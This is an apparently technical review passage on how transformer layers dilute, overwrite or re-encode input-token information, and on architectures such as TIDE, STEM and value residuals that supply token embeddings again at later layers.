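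Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight a path the states follow through the layers. They rescaled every layer's step to length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1, L mutually perpendicular steps score √L, and steps that mostly cancel score more. The average was 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for untrained ones. In a 32-layer model, perpendicular steps would score 5.66, and a score of 4.25 would mean that pairs of steps have an average cosine of about 0.025. So over the full depth, the layers' steps reinforce one another slightly more than they cancel. The score uses only these steps, so it doesn't show whether they point against the embedding.

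The rate of dilution probably changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the state grew faster than the sublayers' outputs. Relative to the state, the outputs stayed at a similar size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Normalisation partly explains why the state outgrew the outputs. Each sublayer receives an input of standard size, so before training its output has the same expected length at every depth. Later sublayers could make up for the longer state with larger weights, but most training procedures include weight decay, which discourages large weights.

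If the additions are mostly unrelated to the token, dilution should therefore be faster in the first half of the model. This fits the fall in probe accuracy up to mid-depth, but not the partial recovery afterwards. A single layer can also account for much of the dilution. In Song and Zhong's test on random tokens, GPT-2's first layer lengthened the average state more than all 48 layers do in the example.

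### Gradient shares in BERT

The gradients that Brunner and colleagues used to compare neighbouring tokens also show how a token's influence on its own state changes with depth. For the state h_j(l) at position j and the input vector x_i at position i, they defined the share

c_ij(l) = ‖∂h_j(l)/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_j(l)/∂x_k‖

where the sum includes every input position. The median share of the token at the state's own position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. Equal shares among 58 tokens, the average length of their inputs, would be 1.7% each, so the token still had about six times an equal share at the end.

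In the first three layers, the token at the state's own position always contributed the most to it. Another token contributed more at 18% of positions in layer 6 and at 30% in the last two layers. Distant tokens also gained influence with depth, and as a group, those more than ten positions away contributed most in the deeper layers.

Dilution would produce this pattern, but a gradient share does not measure the amount of information. The share can fall even if the token's own effect stays the same. Suppose the derivative for the token itself has size 1 and the derivative for each of the 57 others has size 0.02. The token's share is then 47%. If the others rise to 0.146 each, its share drops to 10.7%, although its own derivative still has size 1.

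Derivatives also describe the effect of small changes to an input vector, whereas identifying a token requires distinguishing vectors that may be far apart. For example, two tokens might have input values of 4 and −4. A state that stores only the sign of the input separates them perfectly, even though its derivative is zero at both values. A state that stores the square has a large derivative at both values, but it equals 16 for both tokens, so it can't separate them.

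The results for BERT confirm that an input token can remain identifiable without having the largest gradient share. A linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search identified 93% of input tokens at layer 12, but at 30% of positions another token had a larger gradient share than the position's own input token.

The shares don't rule out overwriting either, because dividing by the total over all tokens discards the absolute size of the derivatives. In models that normalise only a copy of the state, that size would reveal overwriting. The derivative of the state with respect to its own input equals the identity matrix plus the derivatives of all the additions. If the additions cancelled the token, their derivatives would sum to nearly the negative of the identity along the directions that distinguish tokens, leaving a total near zero in those directions. In BERT, a small derivative wouldn't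 be enough to show overwriting, because BERT normalises the sum after each sublayer. An embedding would therefore shrink as other content arrived, even if no layer cancelled any of it.

### Writes that oppose the current state

A single MLP neuron can clear a component from the stream. If its input weights form a unit vector w and its output weights are −w, it adds −ReLU(w · h)w, which removes a positive component along w and leaves a negative one unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights, which may do this. We can't tell from the weights alone whether these neurons act on the current token's embedding, because the component they clear could come from any earlier layer.

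Normalisation makes precise cancellation difficult. If a neuron has to remove a component of length 4 from a state of length 20, its input after normalisation is 4/20 = 0.2, and an output weight of −20 removes the component exactly. In another context, the same component may be part of a state of length 25. The neuron's input is then 0.16, so it removes only 3.2 and leaves 0.8. Dilution does not require this calibration, because almost any large addition to the state will dilute the component.

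To look for cancellation, Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems and measured the cosine between each layer's addition and the state that entered the layer. The cosine was close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then mainly negative until about the middle of the model, where it turned positive. They interpret negative values as a sign that a layer is erasing features and positive values as a sign that it is strengthening them.

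Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same sequence in 12 models with the Qwen2.5 architecture, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured where the cosine changed from negative to positive on three sets of problems. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and problem set, the change happened between 56% and 75% of the way through the model. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set, at 43%.

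However, we can infer little about the token from a negative cosine with the whole state. Suppose the state is (1, 8), where the first coordinate holds the token and the second holds what earlier layers added.

| Layer adds | Cosine with the state | New state | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | −0.99 | (1, 6) | Unchanged, and a larger share of the state |
| (−1, 0.125) | 0 | (0, 8.125) | Completely removed |

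The first addition points almost exactly opposite to the state and partly reverses the dilution of the token. The second deletes the token, even though its cosine of zero would normally indicate new content. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss new features when a layer writes them while erasing or strengthening others.

The cosine between a layer's input and its output has a similar weakness. In the second case it is 0.99, so the layer appears to do almost nothing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that this cosine is often only weakly or moderately correlated with how much performance drops when a layer is removed. Removing layer 16 of OLMo, for example, showed that it was critical to performance, although its cosine had made it seem unimportant.

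The depth at which writes oppose the state also fits poorly with the idea that layers mainly erase input that later positions no longer use. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one position with an average state and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. On an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until the middle of the model, and the replacement had little effect after that. If layers were erasing unused tokens, most of the opposing writes should come in the second half. In the 70B model they came in the first half, so they may mainly correct what other layers wrote.

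### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured such corrections most clearly in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, comparing the additions of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the additions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and in some cases −0.4. If two additions have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that, on net, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The additions of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other. The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two thirds of each of these models and was absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

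This is unlikely to be chance. An average of −0.2 is more than ten times larger in magnitude than the typical cosine between random directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Real layers use some directions much more than others, but even when Patrawala and colleagues allowed for that, a typical case was about three standard deviations from what independent layers would produce. In OLMo 7B, there was no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear after 21% and continued to strengthen.

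Scaling the earlier layer's addition before it reached the later layer tested whether the later layer responds to it. The cosine became more negative in nearly direct proportion to the addition's size, up to double the original. Removing the addition often made the cosine positive, meaning that the later layer supplied part of what was missing. The opposition therefore depends on what the earlier layer wrote and is not a fixed offset.

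The number of corrections varied by token. Patrawala and colleagues counted a pair of adjacent layers as a correction if its cosine was below −0.1. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, the line-break token averaged 12.4 corrections and "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation had many corrections, while the BOS token had none. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that tokens whose meaning depends on context need more correction, and that a layer may add several interpretations that the next layer removes.

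The results show that layers cancel some of what other layers add, but not that any layer cancels any of the input, because the comparison leaves out the embedding. If the embedding behaved like one more layer's addition, only the first layer would systematically oppose it, since layers further apart do not cancel on average. Including the embedding would make the experiment a version of the projection test.

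A further analysis seems to show complete cancellation, but it can't distinguish this from re-encoding. If J is the Jacobian of a layer's addition, a small change Δ in the state becomes Δ + JΔ after the layer. The layer cancels Δ completely if Δ is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue −1. Patrawala and colleagues computed eigenvalues of the symmetrised matrix (J + Jᵀ)/2 and examined the 50 directions most prominent in the previous layer's addition. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, so layers seem to cancel changes in some directions and strengthen them in others. Elsewhere, the eigenvalues clustered around zero.

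Symmetrising the matrix hides content that a layer moves elsewhere. Suppose a layer responds to a change of (1, 0) by adding (−1, 1), and to a change of (0, 1) by adding (−1, −1). The changes become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the layer has rotated them by a quarter turn without losing anything. But both eigenvalues of the symmetrised matrix are −1, as they would be if the layer had deleted both changes. The singular values of I + J would distinguish the two cases, because they are all 1 for the rotation and all 0 for deletion.

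### Similar layers and persistent paths

Other recent studies follow the state through the whole model. The effective depth of Gahtan and colleagues summarises how similar the layers' states are:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here ρ(k) is the average CKA similarity between layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. The result is L if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical up to rotation and scale. Most models fall below the value expected if the layers' additions were unrelated. The embedding, which stays in the sum and makes layers more alike, does not alone explain this, because every model still fell below the reference value when Gahtan and colleagues included a persistent initial state in it.

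Effective depth cannot show what happens to a token's identity. It uses CKA to compare states averaged over each passage, and CKA is unaffected by rotations, even those that stop a readout fitted before the rotation from working. Training also has little effect on the measure. Effective depth divided by the number of layers was 0.046 for trained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.035 for the same architecture with random weights. For OLMo-2-13B, it was 0.029 with both trained and random weights.

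Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, tested what layers add by feeding it back to an earlier layer. In Gemma 3 4B, they took the difference between the states at layers 18 and 9, scaled it, and added it at layer 9 in another pass. This reduced perplexity from 23.7 to 21.9. Feeding back the full state from layer 18 reduced it to 22.8, and feeding back the state from layer 9 raised it to 23.9. Larger and smaller Gemma models and a Qwen3 model gave similar results.

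The difference between two layers is therefore useful to the model, but it reflects what was removed as well as what was added. If the state changes from (4, 0) to (0, 3), the difference is (−4, 3). Adding it back at the earlier layer supplies the new 3 and subtracts the old 4. Either effect could improve the predictions, so the gain doesn't show that the original content survived.

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, instead tried to simulate how states move through Pythia-160M. For each vocabulary item, he averaged the states at all positions where that item was the next token. He then fitted a law for each layer,

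z(l+1) = z(l) + f_l(z(l)) + noise

where z is the average state reduced to 16 coordinates. Starting from real values at the input, he applied the fitted laws one after another with fresh noise at each layer. The simulated states ended up too close together, with only 0.53 of the real spread in the middle of the model.

When each simulated item took all its noise from the path of a single real item, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real value at every layer except the last, where it was 0.47 times. Persistent differences explain this because they accumulate, while independent ones partly cancel. Twelve independent deviations of length 1 typically add up to a length of √12, or about 3.5, while the same deviation repeated 12 times adds up to 12.

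Something specific to each vocabulary item therefore influences its path through most of the model. But that item is the next token, so the path for "dog" starts from the average embedding of words that come before it, such as "the" and "her". The persistent component could reflect the context or the developing prediction rather than the input token. The 16 coordinates also capture only 12% of the variation at the input, compared with 79% in the middle layers, so they miss most of the differences between starting states. Averaging by input token and separately tracking the direction of its embedding would test dilution more directly.

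### Separating overwriting from re-encoding

None of these measurements can distinguish deleting information about a token from moving it to other directions. A better test would be to run the model on two texts that differ only in the current token. In a causal model, the states at earlier positions are identical for both texts, so any difference between the two states at the current position comes from the token. The two-dimensional tokens at (4, 0) and (−4, 0) illustrate the expected result.

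| What the layer does | States afterwards | Difference | Projection on the original difference | Length of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilutes | (4, 40), (−4, 40) | (8, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| Overwrites | (0, 3), (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Re-encodes | (0, 4), (0, −4) | (0, 8) | 0 | 8 |

The projection alone distinguishes dilution from overwriting and re-encoding, and the length then distinguishes those two from each other. Real layers will probably do some of each, so it would be useful to measure how much of the difference stays in place, moves or disappears at each layer. The collision test that Nikolaou and colleagues ran with every possible last token could provide these measurements if it recorded the states at every layer.

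The length of the difference should be divided by the length of the state, because a layer that doubles the whole state also doubles the difference. This ratio gives the relative size of the difference that the next sublayer receives. Linear and non-linear probes, fitted separately at each layer, would then show whether the remaining difference identifies the token in contexts the probes haven't seen. A large difference doesn't guarantee this, because the same token could move the state in a different direction in every context.

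A causal test, following the design of Patrawala and colleagues, could scale the original token difference at the input to one layer and measure the layer's response. A layer that only dilutes the token would not write against the difference. A layer that overwrites the token would write against the difference more strongly as the difference grew. A layer that re-encodes the token would do the same, but would also write more along some other direction.

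The choice of token pairs also matters. "Barack" and "Angela" are usually followed by different tokens, so their final states must differ even if they encode only the prediction. "Sofa" and "couch" often have the same continuations. If the difference between such words shrank much more with depth than the difference between words with different continuations, the layers would be removing the part of the token's identity that the prediction does not need.

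## Models that supply the token again at every layer

If a model predicts worse because its layers dilute or overwrite information about the input token, giving those layers the token again should improve its predictions. Several groups have built models that do this. However, supplying the token again often adds parameters and may make training easier, so better predictions alone don't show that the layers had diluted or overwritten the information.

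### How TIDE works

In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained Llama-type models with K extra embedding tables, each with a row for every vocabulary item. For an input token v, the model looks up v's row in each table and applies RMSNorm to get the vectors M₁(v) to M_K(v). These vectors depend only on the token, so every layer can use the same ones.

In layer l, a linear router reads n(l), the normalised state after attention, and computes K + 1 weights that sum to one:

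α(l) = softmax(W(l) n(l))

The layer then adds a weighted sum of the token's vectors to its usual update:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l) + Σ α_k(l) M_k(v)

With two tables, M₁ = (1, 0) and M₂ = (0, 1), router weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 would add (0.3, 0.1) to the state, because the last weight belongs to an empty slot that adds nothing.

In the model with 1 billion parameters, each table has 128,256 rows of 2,048 numbers, or 263 million parameters. Eight tables add 2.1 billion parameters and 24 add 6.3 billion. The computation grows much less, because the model reads only one row per table for each token. Generating a token took 13.4 milliseconds with 24 tables and 11.1 milliseconds without any.

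### Gains by task and token frequency

Jaiswal and colleagues say in their introduction that their models range from 350 million to 1 billion parameters, but their benchmark results cover models with 750 million to 3 billion. The table shows perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word; accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions; and average accuracy on eight tasks.

| Model | Extra tables | LAMBADA perplexity | BoolQ | Average |
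|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750M | 0 | 5.63 | 63.5% | 59.7% |
| 750M | 8 | 5.18 | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| 1B | 0 | 5.19 | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| 1B | 2 | 4.97 | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| 1B | 8 | 4.89 | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| 1B | 24 | 4.60 | 69.5% | 63.7% |
| 3B | 0 | 4.00 | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| 3B | 8 | 3.86 | 72.3% | 68.3% |

For the 1B model with eight tables, BoolQ accounts for 60% of the average gain. The other seven tasks improved by about 0.7 points on average. On OpenBookQA, the same model gained 3.2 points, but the versions with 2 and 24 tables lost up to 1.2 points, so some of these differences may be noise.

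Jaiswal and colleagues sorted the tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into ten equal groups by frequency. With eight tables, the 1B model's loss fell by 0.704 nats on the rarest group and by 0.068 nats on the most common. The drop on the rarest group doubled the typical probability of the correct token, but only from about 0.0004 to 0.0008.

The standard model's loss was about 7.8 nats on the rarest group and 2.8 on the most common. This gap suggests that the groups contain the tokens to be predicted, whereas TIDE's tables supply the input token. If a tokenizer splits a name into a common first piece and a rare second piece, the tables could store the likely continuation in the row for the first piece. This would improve prediction of the rare piece without preserving the rare piece's identity.

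Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the gain to a stronger training signal. A token that occurs once in WikiText would, at the same frequency, occur about 1,660 times in 200 billion training tokens. The K extra rows for this token together receive K times the squared gradient of a single row. But these rows add parameters for a rare token without adding training examples, because each row still receives a gradient only when the token occurs. Adam, the optimiser Jaiswal and colleagues used, also largely cancels differences in gradient scale.

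### What the router selects

The published router weights cover only the last layer. In that layer, the router gave the empty slot a weight of 0.53 for the rarest tokens and 0.89 for the most common, so the model used its tables more for rare tokens. One of the eight tables received 0.31 for rare tokens.

A vector added at the last layer passes through only the final normalisation and the unembedding, so it directly changes the scores of possible next tokens. It can improve the prediction by storing which tokens usually follow the input token, even if the state already identifies the input token perfectly.

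Jaiswal and colleagues removed the added vector from one layer at a time in the model with 24 tables. Removing it from the first layer (layer 0) raised perplexity more than tenfold on all three test sets. Removing it from layer 1 raised perplexity by 8–13%, and removing it from any one of layers 4 to 12 raised perplexity by less than about 2%. The effect was larger again at layer 13. They conclude that token information from the early layers persists for several layers before the model needs it again.

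The first-layer result can't be due to token information fading, because the original embedding has only just entered the residual stream. The model probably learned to treat the first added vector as part of its embedding. *STAPLE* (2026) shows a similar problem with removal tests. It added 12 token tables to a pretrained model and trained it further. Removing all the tables then lowered the average benchmark score from 45.6 to 32.2. The model without the tables was not equivalent to the original, because its other weights had adapted to them.

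### Whether the states of similar tokens collapse

Jaiswal and colleagues also say that standard models suffer from "contextual collapse", in which different tokens in similar contexts have almost indistinguishable states. They ran a standard 1B model on template sentences that differed in one token, such as "their" and "there", "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or the years 1847 and 1849. The paper gives the number of templates inconsistently, as both 150 and 250. The average distance between the two tokens' states stayed near zero through most layers and grew only in the last few, where the states for the two years were still close.

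Representations a small distance apart are still different, and the injectivity theorem implies that exact collisions are almost impossible. The growth near the output also suggests the difference had survived, because a causal model can't restore a lost difference when the preceding text is the same. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) also found that the effect of replacing a token generally grew with depth, although it fell at the last layer.

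As in the collision tests, raw distances grow with the length of the states. Two vectors of length 1 at a 60-degree angle are a distance of 1 apart. If both grow to length 50 without changing direction, the distance becomes 50. On a colour scale that covers both values, the early layers would look collapsed even though the angle never changed.

Dividing by the length of the states, as von Strauss did, would correct for this. Comparison with the distances between unrelated tokens, such as "ibuprofen" and "table", would then show whether similar tokens are unusually close. TIDE increased the raw distances, especially from the middle layers onwards, but the added vectors can also lengthen the states, so this result needs the same corrections.

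### A limit on what an MLP can separate

The argument for collapse includes a bound on what one MLP can do with two nearly equal inputs. Let δ be the distance between the inputs and C the distance between the outputs the task requires. The MLP's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can magnify any distance, so its two outputs are at most Lδ apart. At least one of them must therefore miss its target by

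(C − Lδ) / 2

or more. With C = 10, L = 5 and δ = 0.2, the outputs can be at most 1 apart, so one must miss by at least 4.5. With δ = 2, the expression is zero and the bound rules nothing out.

The mathematics is correct, but δ should be the distance after normalisation, because the MLP receives the normalised states. Without learned scaling, RMSNorm gives a state with 2,048 dimensions a length of about 45. If two states have length 2 and are 0.2 apart, normalisation increases their distance to about 4.5. Lδ is then about 23, more than the required 10, so the bound no longer applies.

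Several layers can also magnify a difference that one MLP cannot. If each of 24 layers increased the difference by 20%, it would be about 80 times as large after the last one. Similar tokens also often need similar predictions, so C may be small for exactly the pairs that lie close together.

### Separating identity from extra parameters

Jaiswal and colleagues did not compare TIDE with a standard model that has the same total number of parameters, so their results can't show how much of the gain comes from the token's identity and how much from the billions of parameters in the tables.

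Google's Gemma 3n has a related design called per-layer embeddings. *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an extra block in each layer that combines a token-specific vector with a gate computed from the state. In one Gemma 3n model, this vector has 256 entries, while the MLP's inner width is 16,384.

A version by Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, removes the separate table. If e is the input embedding and h′ the layer's usual output, it computes

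p = RMSNorm(A e)

h = h′ + RMSNorm(B (GELU(G h′) ⊙ p))

where A, B and G are matrices specific to the layer, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every layer still receives the token, but the matrices are the same for all tokens. Removing the table improved performance as well as reducing cost, so this model did not need the table's extra parameters. A further version without the whole path would show whether supplying the embedding again helps. The result may not carry over to next-token prediction, because EmbeddingGemma 2 reads the whole text at once and learns to produce one vector for it.

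In a standard gated MLP, one matrix produces content and another produces a gate that scales it. Sadhukhan and colleagues' method, STEM, replaces the content matrix with a table, and the layer looks up the current token's row. In models with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by up to 3–4%. Replacing the gate matrix instead lowered performance, although it supplies the token just as often and needs a table of the same size, so how the model uses the token also matters.

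They also compared STEM with hash-layer models that have the same total number of parameters. A hash layer uses the token's ID to choose among several MLPs. Because both designs receive the token's identity, the comparison can't show what identity contributes.

In one example, Sadhukhan and colleagues left the text "Country: Spain" unchanged but gave the model the table rows for Germany. The model then gave the capital as Berlin instead of Madrid. It evidently relied more on the supplied rows than on the embedding of "Spain" in its residual stream. But it had learned to use those rows during training, and a standard model may get the same information from the embedding alone.

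*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) replaced the trainable input embeddings with fixed binary codes and reached comparable validation quality, so shared weights can learn useful features from a code that only identifies the token. Giving such a code to every layer of TIDE would be a cleaner control, because it would supply the token's identity without any trainable token-specific parameters.

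### Reusing the first layer's values

Value residuals add almost no parameters. In attention, values are the vectors that a head copies from one position to another. The ResFormer model of Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, mixes the first layer's values into those of every later layer:

V′(l) = λ₁ V(1) + λ₂ V(l)

The first layer computes its values from the embeddings before attention has mixed in other tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested this and other changes on an eight-layer model with 82 million parameters.

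| Change | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.739 |
| First-layer values mixed into later values, both weights 0.5 | 2.712 |
| First-layer queries mixed into later queries | 2.742 |
| First-layer keys mixed into later keys | 2.746 |
| First-layer values added to attention's output at the same position | 3.137 |
| Embedding added to later states, both learned weights starting at 0.5 | 2.781 |
| Embedding added to later states, its learned weight starting at 0 | 2.722 |
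| Embedding left out of the stream after the first layer | 2.780 |

The last row shows that the usual residual path for the embedding is useful. Supplying the embedding again at later layers also helps, but only if the model starts training without this extra copy and learns how much of it to add. This is consistent with dilution.

Reusing the values works best with the current layer's attention weights, which carry the early information to other positions. Some of the gain may come from better access to preceding tokens. Adding the same values only at their own position was very harmful, though this version had no learned weight that could scale the addition down.

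Extra parameters can't explain the gain, because the loss still fell to 2.696 in a variant whose last three layers had no value matrices of their own and used only first-layer values. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) describes a similar model, SkipV1Former, that replaces half the value heads in deeper layers with first-layer heads and still improves perplexity.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether ResFormer's advantage came from easier optimisation by training it and the standard model at five learning rates. ResFormer was better at every rate, including the standard model's best. Its first-layer value matrix received gradients about twice as large as the standard model's, but doubling the learning rate for this matrix in the standard model brought no significant improvement. Faster learning in the first layer is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, although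 the shortcut could help training in other ways.

Supplying the embedding again does not always help. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tried it in a looped model, which runs the same layers several times. Before each loop, the model joined the original embedding to the current state and projected the result back to the usual size. Training loss was 1.90–1.91 in all four versions that did this, compared with 1.78 when the embedding was not supplied again. The projection replaced the path that carries the state forward unchanged, so that change may itself have raised the loss.

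Value residuals showed no clear benefit in an independent test. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and compared them on 12 benchmarks. The value-residual model averaged 48.46%, compared with 48.29% for three standard models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points. DenseFormer, which gives each layer a weighted average of all earlier states including the embedding, scored 48.09%. Both differences from the standard models are smaller than that standard deviation, but Zhao and colleagues trained each modified model only once, and a small improvement in loss might not show up in benchmark scores. TIDE's average gains of 1.0 to 2.3 points are much larger than the standard deviation, though scores on its own set of eight benchmarks may vary more between training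 runs.
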